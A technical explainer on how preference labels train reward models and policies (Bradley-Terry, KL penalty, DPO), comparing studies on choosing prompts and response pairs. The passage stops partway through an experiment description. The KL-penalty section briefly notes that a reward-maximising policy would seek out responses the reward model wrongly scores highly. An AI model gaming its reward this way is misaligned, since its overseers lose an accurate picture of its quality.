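# Choosing Which Prompts and Response Pairs to Label for Reward Models, and How Preference-Data Quality Affects Fine-Tuning

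## How comparisons train a reward model and a language model

Preference fine-tuning is a late stage in training a language model. The model has already learned to continue text from a very large corpus and has usually been trained on good answers that people wrote. In preference fine-tuning, a person or another model reads two responses to the same prompt, called a response pair, and marks the better one. This mark is called a preference label. Training then makes responses like the marked one more likely. The best-known version of the method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which became prominent with ChatGPT.

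Developers use comparisons partly because people find it much easier to pick the better of two answers than to write an ideal one. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, puts the 2026 price of one human preference label at about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten dollars per prompt, while a label from a strong language model costs less than a cent. Models also learn more from some labels than from others, and from some they learn the wrong thing. The calculation that updates a model from a label explains both facts.

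### One prompt, from label to policy

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), takes an example from PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated the responses of 21 language models. The prompt asks who the president of South Africa is. Flan-T5-XXL, an older model from Google, answers "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa and adds that political positions change, so it is worth checking a recent source. GPT-4's response is labeled as the chosen one. The training data includes the prompt, the chosen response and the rejected response, but not the reason for the choice. The label would be the same if the participant had liked the response's politeness or length and not noticed the name.

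The reward model is usually a language model with its final layer replaced by one that outputs a single number, the reward. Suppose that before training on this label, it gives both responses a score of 0.4. The label ranks GPT-4's response higher, so training adjusts the parameters to raise that response's score somewhat and lower the other's. The same parameters score all other responses to every prompt, so those scores change too. Responses with correct names may score higher, but so may long responses and those with cautious endings. A limited set of labels can therefore train the model to score responses to prompts that nobody labelled, but anything it learns wrongly also affects those scores.

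Reinforcement learning then fine-tunes the language model, which is called the policy at this stage. The policy writes new responses to a set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy in small steps to make high-scoring responses more likely. Early systems usually used proximal policy optimisation (PPO). No person reads the new responses, so what the PRISM participant meant by the label reaches the policy only through the reward model's scores.

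### From reward gap to probability

The link between scores and labels is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952 and assumes that the chance of preferring one response depends only on the difference between the two rewards. For a prompt $x$ with responses $y_1$ and $y_2$,

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\sigma$ the logistic function. Adding ten points to every score changes nothing, so a reward of 3.2 has no meaning alone. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labels that actually came in:

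$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big),$$

averaged over all pairs, with $y_c$ the chosen and $y_r$ the rejected response.

| Reward gap | Chance that the label favours the higher-scoring response | Loss if it does | Loss if it favours the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 4.02 |

A label pushes the two scores apart with a strength equal to one minus the probability the model had already given that label. At a gap of 4, a label that agrees with the scores has a strength of about 0.02, while one that contradicts them has a strength of 0.98, about 55 times as much. A contradicting label therefore teaches the model the most when it is right and does the most damage when the labeller misclicked, and the loss treats both cases the same way.

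Bradley-Terry is an approximation that reduces everything people might value in a response to one number and, in its basic form, treats all labellers as having the same preferences. One common fix, which Liu and colleagues describe, multiplies the reward gap by a reliability factor for each labeller. If the gap is 2, a labeller with a factor of 0.5 is predicted to choose the higher-reward response 73% of the time instead of 88%. The loss also does not depend on how strongly the labeller preferred one response. Some early projects collected labels on an eight-point scale from "much better" to "much worse", but Lambert notes that they still reduced each label to a win or loss before training the reward model.

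### The reward objective and the penalty for drift

A policy that simply maximised reward would soon find responses on which the reward model is wrong. The standard objective therefore charges the policy for moving away from its starting point:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

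Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the frozen starting model, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's responses. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and a response has become ten times as likely as it was under the starting model, its reward falls by 0.23 points. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty: it keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer.

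In the exact solution to this objective, the odds of one response over another equal their odds under the starting model times $e^{\text{gap}/\beta}$, where the gap is the difference in their rewards. For a gap of 1, a $\beta$ of 1 multiplies the odds by 2.7, and a $\beta$ of 0.1 multiplies them by about 22,000. When the penalty is weak (a small $\beta$), a small error in the reward model can therefore change behaviour a great deal.

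### How DPO skips the reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, reads that solution backwards. If the best policy shifts the log-odds between two responses by the reward gap divided by $\beta$, then $\beta$ times the shift in log-odds is the reward gap. The policy already contains an implicit reward model, and nobody needs to train a separate one. Putting the shift into the Bradley-Terry loss gives

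$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} \;-\; \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right).$$

At the first step the policy and the starting model are identical, so both logarithms are zero and every pair has a loss of 0.69. Training then raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, giving the most weight to pairs that the implicit reward ranks in the wrong order. Because the loss depends only on this relative probability, the chosen response can become less likely during training. Lambert notes that both responses often do, the rejected one by more, and that researchers do not understand well where the lost probability goes.

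DPO is simpler and takes less compute than PPO with a reward model, because the policy doesn't generate responses during training. This is also its main weakness, since plain DPO learns only from the pairs already in the dataset, whatever their source, while a reward model can score new responses as the policy changes.

### What a data collector decides

Choosing prompts is the first step in building that dataset because the prompts determine which topics and skills the labels will cover. A collector with a million candidate prompts and money for ten thousand labels can choose prompts at random or rank them with a selection rule, a formula that estimates how useful a label on each prompt would be.

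The next choice is which models write the responses. On-policy pairs contain responses written by the current version of the policy, while off-policy pairs contain responses from other models or earlier versions of the policy. If the policy in training is, say, a new 8-billion-parameter model, both responses in the South African pair are off-policy. Lambert warns that people who work with preference data use "on-policy" more loosely, for anything from the same family of models. The argument for on-policy pairs is that the training signal applies to text the policy would really produce, whereas off-policy pairs are favored because they already exist and because a stronger model can supply a better response than the policy can write.

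A prompt with two responses has only one pair to compare, but a prompt with thirty has 435, so a budget of one label per prompt means choosing among them. Comparing two nearly identical responses provides little information. A label also adds little when the outcome was predictable, which is the intuition behind Fisher information, a statistical measure of how much a label can reveal about a model's parameters.

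The label may come from a paid annotator, a user of a product, or a judge model, which is a language model or reward model that supplies labels in place of people. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while model labels have little noise but much bias. Noise tends to average out over many labels, but bias does not, since a judge model biased toward long answers will reward length on every prompt. Whatever the source of the label, "chosen" means only that the response was the better of the two. The reward model can still learn from the difference when both responses are wrong.

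Finally, the collector can gather comparisons all at once or in rounds. Fine-tuning changes what the policy writes, so a reward model that ranked earlier responses well may not have been trained on anything like the new ones. Lambert describes a small contract with a data vendor, worth about $500,000, that runs for about six weeks with weekly deliveries and in which the buyer expects to discard more of the early batches than of the late ones. Meta collected preference data for Llama 2 in 14 stages. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) automates this cycle. For each batch of prompts, a pool of models writes responses, a reward model predicts a score and an error margin for each response, a rule picks two, and a judge model labels them. The reward model then trains on all the labels so far before the next batch.

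### Two reasons for an uncertain prediction

Many selection rules choose pairs on which the reward model is uncertain. A predicted probability of 0.50 can have two causes. The two responses may be equally good, in which case reasonable people will disagree and another label is close to a coin toss. This is called aleatoric uncertainty. The uncertainty is epistemic if the model has not yet learned which response is better, although a careful reader could tell. More labels reduce this second kind of uncertainty.

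An ensemble of several reward estimates can distinguish the two. The estimates are often small networks on top of one shared language model, trained on the same labels but from different random starting values. Suppose five estimates all give a reward gap of 0 on one pair, so each predicts a 0.50 probability that the first response is preferred. On another pair, their gaps are −3, −2, 0, 2 and 3, and their predictions range from 0.05 to 0.95. The average prediction is 0.50 for both pairs, but the estimates disagree on the second, and a label will show which of them were wrong.

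*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for measuring this uncertainty, sets out the standard decomposition. With $Y$ the label (1 or 0), $X$ the pair and $\theta$ the parameters of one estimate,

$$\mathrm{Var}[Y\mid X] = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_\theta\big[\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X;\theta]\big]}_{\text{epistemic}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\mathrm{Var}[Y\mid X;\theta]\big]}_{\text{aleatoric}}.$$

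Both example pairs have a total variance of 0.25. The epistemic part is zero for the pair on which all five estimates agree and 0.14, more than half of the total, for the other. The spread among the estimates also gives an error margin for each reward. If two responses each score 1.0, give or take 0.5, the reward gap could be anywhere from −1 to 1, and the preference probability anywhere from 0.27 to 0.73.

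Real ensembles measure ignorance less accurately than this. In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022), the ensemble's epistemic uncertainty correlated only weakly with the model's errors. The paper suggests that the members may have been too similar, since they all started from the same language model. When all the members make the same mistake on a pair, they agree, so a rule that selects pairs by disagreement will skip the pairs that would help them most.

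### How experiments measure success

The simplest measure of a reward model is its accuracy on held-out pairs. The experimenter sets some labelled pairs aside, trains on the rest, and counts how often the reward model scores the chosen response above the rejected one. Guessing gives 50%, and the maximum is below 100% because the test labels are noisy too. On pairs with a true reward gap of 1, for example, a perfect reward model would agree with only 73% of the labels. (*RewardUQ* calls this accuracy "win rate", a term that usually means something else, as explained below.) Held-out pairs also tend to resemble the training pairs, and Liu and colleagues stress that good accuracy on them doesn't guarantee good accuracy on the responses a policy will write once it is being trained to maximize the reward.

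Reward-model benchmarks replace the experimenter's own pairs with a fixed public test. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) has 1,865 prompts in six domains: factuality, precise instruction following, mathematics, safety, focus (whether a response stays on topic) and ties. In the first five domains, each prompt comes with one correct response and three wrong ones, and the reward model earns the point only if it scores the correct one highest, so random guessing gives 25%. The ties domain has questions with many right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. The reward model should score every right answer above every wrong one, by a margin larger than the differences among the right answers.

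The best reward model in the paper averaged 84.1 across domains but scored only 66.3 on precise instruction following, which tests constraints such as avoiding the letter "u". The average gives each domain equal weight, so the 102 ties prompts count for as much as the 495 focus prompts. Instruction following has only 160 prompts, so a score in the sixties has a standard error of almost four points, and small differences in that domain are weak evidence that one model is better. Whether a higher benchmark score leads to a better fine-tuned policy has to be tested separately.

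Best-of-N sampling tests a reward model in conditions closer to actual use, without any further training. The policy generates N responses to a prompt, and the reward model selects the one it scores highest. If the selected responses are better than average by some outside standard, the reward model's scores reflect real differences in quality. Raising N makes it more likely that the samples include a good response, but also that they include a bad one that happens to score well.

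Downstream performance is how well the policy does after fine-tuning. One measure is the win rate against a baseline, which is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the policy's response to that of a fixed comparison model, so 50% means parity. The judge may be a person but is often a language model, as in AlpacaEval 2, and such judges tend to favour long responses and responses that resemble their own. If a policy learns from one model's labels and a similar model then judges it, its win rate may rise for reasons that no user would notice.

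Capability benchmarks avoid that problem by checking answers against a fixed standard. GSM8K contains grade-school math problems with known answers, IFEval contains instructions that a program can check were followed, and TruthfulQA contains questions likely to elicit popular misconceptions. Their coverage is narrow because tone, tact and usefulness, which are much of the reason for collecting preferences, have no fixed correct answers.

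## Which prompts to label

A prompt affects training only through models' responses to it and the label on a pair of those responses. Changing the prompts therefore also changes the responses, the reward gaps and the labels, so it is hard to tell which change affected the results.

### Choosing prompts by the spread of scores

In *AIR*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) try to separate these effects by varying one part of a preference dataset at a time (the annotation method, the prompts or the way of pairing responses) and keeping the other two the same. Their prompts come from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with chatbots, and UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset with about 60,000 prompts. A pool of 17 open models writes the responses, and a judge model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, scores each one from 0 to 9. The researchers train a copy of the same 8-billion-parameter model on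 each version of the dataset with plain DPO and test it on six benchmarks.

He et al. rank prompts by the variance in the scores of five responses from different models. A prompt whose responses score 7, 8, 8, 8 and 9 has a variance of 0.4, while one with scores of 2, 5, 6, 8 and 9 has a variance of 6. Policies trained on prompts with a variance of 1.5 or less beat those trained on higher-variance prompts by 3.7 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.6 on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user questions on which a judge model compares answers. They also beat policies trained on prompts that two judge models had given top marks for quality, by 2.2 points on average. Prompts with several turns of conversation helped only on the second turn of MT-Bench, a two-turn chat benchmark.

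He and colleagues explain this by the kind of difference a label captures. If all five responses are decent, the label depends on a subtle difference, whereas a wide spread in scores often means that one response failed in an obvious way. Another possible explanation is that scores near the top of a scale cannot spread far, so low-variance prompts may be the ones with good responses, which He and colleagues also find helpful in themselves.

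A second experiment partly separates the two. He et al. improve a dataset of 14,000 pairs step by step. Ordinary preference data gives an average score of 40.37, simpler annotation raises it to 42.15, and better-chosen pairs raise it to 44.61. Low-variance prompts, added last, raise it to 45.68, so they add 1.07 points even when the pairs have already been selected for quality and reward gap. Almost all of this gain comes from the three benchmarks that a judge model grades. Scores on the other two, which mostly check answers against a fixed standard, changed by +0.27 and −0.1.

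### Evidence for the opposite rule

Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, recommend prompts with a wide spread. The policy writes $n$ responses to a prompt $x$, a reward model gives them rewards $r_1, \dots, r_n$, and the preference variance is

$$\mathrm{PVar}(x) = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i \neq j} \Big(\sigma(r_i - r_j) - \tfrac{1}{2}\Big)^2 .$$

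A prompt's preference variance is 0 when all the responses are equally good and approaches 0.25 when every comparison has a near-certain winner. The prompt "Are you an AI assistant?" has a low variance because the policy nearly always gives the same answer. "How to hack a computer?" has a high variance because some responses comply and others refuse.

Guo and colleagues split each dataset by this measure, using five responses per prompt, and paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback, the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 36.2% with the top half of the prompts, 34.9% with a random half and 34.8% with the bottom half. On prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models, the figures were 36.2%, 33.6% and 32.9%. The order was the same for Mistral-7B on both datasets, though on UltraFeedback the top half beat the random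 half by only 0.2 points.

Their best-known result uses UltraFeedback's original labels, which they describe as human although GPT-4 supplied them. Training on the top 10% of prompts gave a length-corrected win rate of 34.3%, compared with 32.5% for the full dataset. They did not compare this with training on a random 10% of prompts, so the result does not separate the effect of the selection rule from the effect of using less data.

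The paper also proves that a prompt with low preference variance can only produce a small DPO update. The proof applies to the policy's own implicit rewards. The version for an outside reward model adds an error term of at least twice the largest difference between that model's rewards and the implicit ones. If the two rewards differ by more than 0.125 on any response, the error term exceeds 0.25, the maximum possible preference variance. The support for using the rule in practice therefore comes from the experiments.

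The two studies disagree less than it seems, because one favors low variance in scores and the other favors high preference variance, and the same prompt can have both. Suppose one prompt has responses that score 8, 8, 8, 8 and 0, and another has responses that score 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8. The variance of the scores is 10.2 for the first and 2 for the second. If the scores are treated as rewards, the preference variance is 0.10 for the first and 0.13 for the second, because the logistic function limits the effect of one very low score. Both rules would therefore select the second prompt. The studies also use responses from different sources. A wide spread across many models may only mean that a weak model failed, while a wide spread in the policy's own responses means that it can do well on the prompt but doesn't do so reliably.

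Work on mathematical reasoning supports using the second kind of spread. A program checks each answer, so the reward is 1 or 0. If the policy solves a problem in a share $p$ of its attempts, the variance of the reward is $p(1-p)$, which is zero for problems it always or never solves and highest for those it solves half the time. *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2025) drops problems near both extremes and reports average gains of 4.2% and 4.5% on five mathematics benchmarks for models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. In *ReNCE* (2026), keeping only problems that the policy solves in some but no more than half of its attempts worked better than dropping only those it always or never solves. However, these methods need no preference labels, and checking answers with a program leaves little noise in the reward. A judge model's scores can also vary because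 the prompt is ambiguous, in which case a wide spread is a reason to avoid or fix the prompt.

### Rewriting poor prompts

The UltraFeedback dataset includes the prompt "How long is the needle inside the monkey's ear?" One response said 2 cm and another said 2.5 cm, and no label on that pair could teach a model anything useful. In *Instruction Quality Matters*, Lee, Lee and Chang (2026) rewrite such prompts before collecting preferences. They changed this one to ask how long the needles vets use in monkeys' ears typically are, and what procedure they are used for.

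A reward model is used to find the prompts to rewrite. For each of 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts, the policy writes two responses and ArmoRM, a public reward model, scores both. If the lower score is below 0.13, GPT-4o grades the prompt on seven criteria, including clarity, completeness and answerability, and uses its comments to rewrite the prompt. The policy then writes two new responses, and the cycle repeats up to three times. It is unclear how many prompts are rewritten, because the paper says in one place that 0.13 marks the top 30% of the initial rewards and in another that about 30% of prompts are sent for rewriting. If 0.13 does mark the top 30%, at least 70% of the prompts would qualify.

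Lee and colleagues chose this approach after sampling responses to 1,500 prompts that a judge model had graded for quality. With 16 responses per prompt, the best and worst responses had average rewards of 0.150 and 0.092 for high-quality prompts, and 0.128 and 0.063 for low-quality prompts. Better prompts thus raised both averages and slightly narrowed the gap between them, which fits the low-variance rule in *AIR*.

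The gains from rewriting vary widely with the setup. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for Llama-3-8B. The first four rows use DPO on a fixed dataset, and the last uses SPA, in which the policy generates and labels new pairs over several rounds.

| Set-up | Original prompts | Rewritten prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM selects prompts and labels pairs | 11.90 | 18.78 |
| ArmoRM selects, OpenAssistant's reward model labels | 11.71 | 13.86 |
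| OpenAssistant's reward model replaces ArmoRM | 16.56 | 17.20 |
| A fine-tuned Llama-3-8B replaces GPT-4o as rewriter | 17.59 | 19.00 |
| Training in rounds with SPA | 21.52 | 21.81 |

The main result is a gain of almost 7 points. A further test, meant to show that the benefit doesn't depend on ArmoRM's biases, used a second reward model to supply the labels. The gain fell to about 2 points, and win rate on MT-Bench dropped from 41.9% to 40.9%, so the benefit mostly remains but is much smaller. The baseline also varies between experiments. DPO on the original prompts scored 11.90 in the main experiment and 17.59 in the one with the smaller rewriter, a difference nearly as large as the main gain.

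When GPT-4o rewrote every prompt once without grading it first, the win rate was 16.23, against 19.54 with grading. This suggests that more than half of the improvement over the 11.90 baseline came from rewriting by a strong model. Discarding poor prompts did worse than keeping them. Simple filtering by reward gave 9.00, and the rule in *R.I.P* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), which drops prompts with a poor rejected response or a wide reward gap, gave 8.63. *R.I.P* itself reports a gain of 9.4% on the same measure with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so the effect of filtering seems to depend heavily on the starting data and model.

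Lee and colleagues also compared the reward model's judgments with people's. Three annotators judged each of 30 prompts with its two responses. The reward model had selected half of the prompts for rewriting. The majority of annotators agreed with the model on whether to rewrite the prompt in 23 of 30 cases (76.7%), and on which response was better in 71.4%. With so few cases, the true rate of agreement on rewriting could plausibly be anywhere from 59% to 88%. The 76.7% figure is also probably too high as a test of the method's assumption that a low-scoring response is a sign of a faulty prompt, because the annotators were instructed to assume the same thing.

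In a separate check on 60 prompts, annotators found that 88.4% of the rewritten prompts kept the core task and 8.3% changed it substantially. One question about chopping vegetables with a corkscrew became an instruction to chop them safely with a knife. Such changes may produce better training pairs, but they also remove odd requests that real users make. Rewriting costs about $0.0026 per prompt, far less than a human label.

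### Prompt quality and topics in public datasets

*When Data is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed et al., 2025) audits five open preference datasets, including UltraFeedback and the one used to train Tülu 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. A judge model rated the quality of every prompt from "very poor" to "excellent" and labeled its difficulty and topic, while a separate reward model scored both responses. In most of the datasets, the chosen responses to higher-rated prompts tended to receive higher rewards.

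This correlation does not show that better prompts cause better training pairs. Hard prompts also had higher rewards, and quality may vary with topic or with the model that wrote the responses. The rejected response's reward also rose with prompt quality, so the gap that DPO learns from may not have changed. Because the Bradley-Terry loss depends only on reward gaps, a reward model could raise the scores of all responses to a well-written prompt by the same amount without increasing its loss.

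The audit's own training runs provide better evidence, and they show that filtering on prompt quality alone made the data slightly worse. Djuhera and colleagues combined the five datasets and kept only prompts rated good or excellent. Llama-3.1-8B trained on this data averaged 53.29 over 14 benchmarks, compared with 53.96 when trained on the unfiltered Tülu 3 data. Qwen-2.5-7B averaged 58.18, compared with 59.56.

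A stricter filter, which also required the reward model to agree with the label, gave an average of 54.16 with Llama but somewhat reduced its ability to follow precise instructions. Djuhera and colleagues report that the filter had cut the share of prompts asking for information from 48.6% to 28.5% and that of reasoning prompts from 19.0% to 5.8%. They then added back mathematics, code, information and reasoning prompts, and the average rose to 56.04 with a dataset 30% smaller than Tülu 3's. They credit the last part of this rise to 3,000 extra prompts. But their published shares imply that information prompts alone grew by about 11,000 in that step, so other prompts must have been removed. The result supports paying attention to topics but does not isolate their effect.

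Adding prompts on a topic does not reliably make a model better at it. *Tulu 3* (2024) tested three sets of synthetic preference data, aimed at instruction following, mathematics and code. Only the instruction-following set improved its target benchmark, and the other two slightly lowered the average score. Developers still balance topics. For example, the *Yi-Lightning Technical Report* (2024), from the Chinese company 01.AI, describes sorting preference prompts by complexity, clarity of intent and domain, and adjusting the mixture accordingly.

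### More prompts or more pairs per prompt

A budget of 10,000 labels could cover one pair on each of 10,000 prompts or four pairs on each of 2,500. *Tulu 3* has the most direct evidence on this choice. Performance rose as the team added distinct prompts. When they instead made several times as many pairs from the four responses that UltraFeedback has for each prompt, the average score barely changed. Those extra pairs reused the same responses, so the experiment provides little evidence about adding pairs with new responses.

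Distinct prompts can include ones the model has already seen. The same team added prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, to their preference data. Prompts the model had already seen in its earlier training on good answers gave better average results than a mixture of seen and unseen prompts.

Newer studies mostly vary the number of candidate responses per prompt but still train on one pair per prompt. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) reports that sampling more responses does not help if the pair is always the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses. *DCRM* (2025) picks pairs by a different rule, and going from five to eight responses raised the length-corrected win rate of Llama-2-7B-Chat from 22.4% to 23.4%. *DCRM* calls this a diminishing return and suggests that responses from a single model soon become too similar. Neither experiment reduces the number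 of prompts to offset the extra responses, so the results don't show how to divide a fixed budget between prompts and responses.

### What a controlled test would hold fixed

Lee and colleagues note that most work on preference data takes the prompts as given. One practical reason is that public datasets already contain several responses to each prompt, so a researcher can test a rule for choosing pairs without generating any text, whereas new prompts need new responses and labels. The theory is also easier for pairs, because rewards for the same prompt share a scale, which may not be true across prompts. Ranking prompts by something other than reward, such as the policy's entropy (how uncertain it is about what to write), avoids the scale problem but still requires generating new responses.

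A fair comparison of prompt sets would use the same number of labels and training steps for each set, along with the same response-writing models, rule for choosing pairs and judge. It would include a random set of equal size, match the sets on topic and repeat each run with several random seeds. The benchmark questions should not resemble one set more than another, since training on prompts similar to AlpacaEval's will tend to raise scores on AlpacaEval.

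Reward gaps and response quality are harder to handle because prompts have their effect partly through them. If the experimenter matches them across sets, the test measures what prompts contribute beyond the pairs they produce. Without matching, it measures the total benefit of choosing better prompts, which is what someone paying for labels needs to know. Running both versions would also help settle the disagreement about spread, provided the experimenter computed score variance and preference variance on the same responses.

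## Choosing pairs by statistical information: a comparison of eight rules

After choosing a prompt, a collector must still choose which of its responses to compare. Ten responses to one prompt make 45 possible pairs, so 500 prompts make 22,500, and the collector may have money for only 500 labels. *Active Reward Modeling* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) compares eight rules for selecting pairs. The two that did best come from experimental design, the branch of statistics that plans measurements to narrow down unknown quantities as much as possible. Both use Fisher information, which the collector can estimate before seeing the label.

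### The Fisher information of one comparison

The last layer of a reward model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds up the results. The features are numbers that the earlier layers compute from the prompt and response. If $w$ is the list of weights and $\Delta = \phi_1 - \phi_2$ is the difference between the two responses' features, the reward gap is $w^\top \Delta$ and the Bradley-Terry probability that the first response wins is $p = \sigma(w^\top \Delta)$.

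Suppose that the features stay fixed and training changes only the weights. Let $Y$ be 1 if the label favours the first response and 0 if it favours the second. The derivative of the loss with respect to $w$ is then $(p - Y)\Delta$, so a label moves the weights along the feature difference, and a surprising label moves them further. Before the label arrives, the expected value of this derivative is zero. The expected value of its square is the Fisher information:

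$$\mathcal{I} = \mathbb{E}\big[(p-Y)^2\big]\,\Delta\Delta^\top = p(1-p)\,\Delta\Delta^\top .$$

The outer product $\Delta\Delta^\top$ is a square matrix that captures the directions in which the two responses differ. The factor $p(1-p)$ is the variance of the label, which is 0.25 when the two responses are equally likely to win and close to 0 when one is almost certain to win. Information from separate labels adds up, and with many labels the inverse of the total approximates the covariance of the errors in the estimated weights.

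With one feature and a true weight of 1, the feature difference $d$ is also the reward gap, and the information is $d^2p(1-p)$.

| Feature difference $d$ | $p$ | $p(1-p)$ | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.197 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.105 | 0.42 |
| 2.4 | 0.92 | 0.076 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.018 | 0.28 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.09 |

An exact tie gives no information about the weight here because both responses have the same feature value, so every weight predicts 50%. At a difference of 6, all weights near the true one predict almost the same outcome, and the label is rarely surprising. Information peaks where $d(2p-1) = 2$, which gives $d \approx 2.4$. A different weight changes the best feature difference, but the best reward gap is still about 2.4.

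With several features, a tie can be much more informative. Suppose the features measure accuracy and detail, each with a weight of 1. If one response is more accurate and the other is more detailed by the same amount, the predicted gap is zero. The label is still useful because it is evidence of how people trade accuracy against detail.

### D-optimal design

A collector who wants to rank sets of pairs needs to reduce the information matrix to one number. D-optimal design uses the determinant. For a batch $C$ of pairs, with $\hat p_i$ the current model's prediction for pair $i$, the score is

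$$S(C) = \det\Big(\sum_{i \in C} \hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)\,\Delta_i\Delta_i^\top\Big).$$

A larger determinant means a smaller region of plausible weights. The table below uses the two features above and a first pair that differs only in accuracy, by 2.4. Each row gives the determinant after adding a second pair, whose feature difference has the same overall length in every row.

| Second pair's difference in accuracy and detail | $p$ for the second pair | Determinant for both pairs |
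|---|---|---|
| (2.4, 0) | 0.92 | 0 |
| (0, 2.4) | 0.92 | 0.19 |
| (1.7, −1.7) | 0.50 | 0.32 |

Repeating the first comparison gives a determinant of zero because neither label provides information about detail. The tie is the best choice. If the collector bought a thousand labels of each kind, the region of plausible weights would be about 22% smaller with the tie than with the pair that differs only in detail.

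The second version of the rule, past-aware D-optimal design, adds the information from labels already collected, $\mathcal{I}_{\text{past}}$, inside the determinant. The basic version scores each batch on its own, so it may keep choosing pairs that repeat information from earlier batches. Stanford's *Action*, a textbook chapter on learning from preferences, derives almost the same matrix from Bayesian statistics. It adds a term for prior beliefs to the labels' total information, which gives the inverse of the posterior covariance of the weights. The prior term keeps the determinant above zero when there are fewer labels than features.

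Checking every possible batch of 500 pairs from 20,000 would take far too long. Shen and colleagues instead start with the whole pool, calculate how much the determinant would fall if each pair alone were given slightly less weight, and keep the pairs with the largest effect. This is fast, but it compares each pair with the pool and not with the rest of the batch, so two nearly identical pairs can both be selected.

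### The six competing rules

The other rules use the same predictions and features in different ways. In the table, $\hat r$ is a predicted reward, $P$ is the pool of candidate pairs, $\ell_i$ is the loss on pair $i$, $a_i$ is that pair's weight, $H$ is entropy, and $\theta$ is the full set of reward model parameters.

| Rule | Formula | What it selects |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | $\sum_{i\in C} \big[\hat p_i \log\tfrac{1}{\hat p_i} + (1-\hat p_i)\log\tfrac{1}{1-\hat p_i}\big]$ | Pairs with predictions closest to 50% |
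| Maximum difference | $\sum_{i\in C} \lvert \hat r_{i,1} - \hat r_{i,2} \rvert$ | Pairs with the widest predicted reward gap |
| Design matrix | $\det\big(\sum_{i\in C} \Delta_i\Delta_i^\top\big)$ | Pairs with large and varied feature differences, whatever the prediction |
| Coreset | $\sum_{i\in C} a_i\,\ell_i(w) \approx \sum_{i\in P} \ell_i(w)$ | A small weighted set on which training gives nearly the same model as training on the whole pool |
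| BatchBALD | $H(Y_C) - \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[H(Y_C \mid \theta)\big]$ | The batch whose labels should reveal most about the parameters |
| Random | $\Pr(i \in C) = \lvert C\rvert / \lvert P\rvert$ | Every pair with equal probability |

The coreset rule's score has no simple closed form, so its formula describes the rule's aim instead. In the one-feature example, the entropy rule would pick the pair with a difference of 0, which carries no information. The maximum-difference and design-matrix rules would pick the largest difference available, even if the outcome were obvious. Muldrew and colleagues (2024), whose experiments are covered in the next section, combine the entropy and maximum-difference rules.

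BatchBALD measures mutual information. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) applies this measure to single pairs, selecting the pair whose label shares the most information with the parameters. The two example pairs from the background section show how this rule differs from the entropy rule. The five reward estimates' predictions average 50% for each pair, so the entropy rule scores both at 0.69. The mutual information is 0 for the pair on which the estimates agree and 0.33 for the pair on which they disagree.

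BatchBALD and D-optimal design are closely related. If the uncertainty about the weights follows a Gaussian distribution, its entropy depends on the determinant of the covariance, so minimising the determinant also minimises the entropy. BatchBALD needs a distribution over all the network's parameters, whereas D-optimal design needs one only for the last layer. Shen and colleagues suggest that this makes D-optimal design more stable.

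### The test on helpful and harmless data

Shen and colleagues tested all eight rules on Anthropic's helpful and harmless datasets, with 40,000 training prompts and 10 responses to each. They used Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Llama-3-8B as base models. The reward model was a small network with three hidden layers. Its input was an embedding, a list of numbers that summarises the text of the prompt and response.

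Each round began with 500 random prompts and 20,000 candidate pairs drawn at random from their responses. A rule selected between 125 and 1,000 of these pairs, an existing, stronger reward model labelled them, and the small network was retrained on all the labels so far. Shen and colleagues repeated each experiment with five random seeds.

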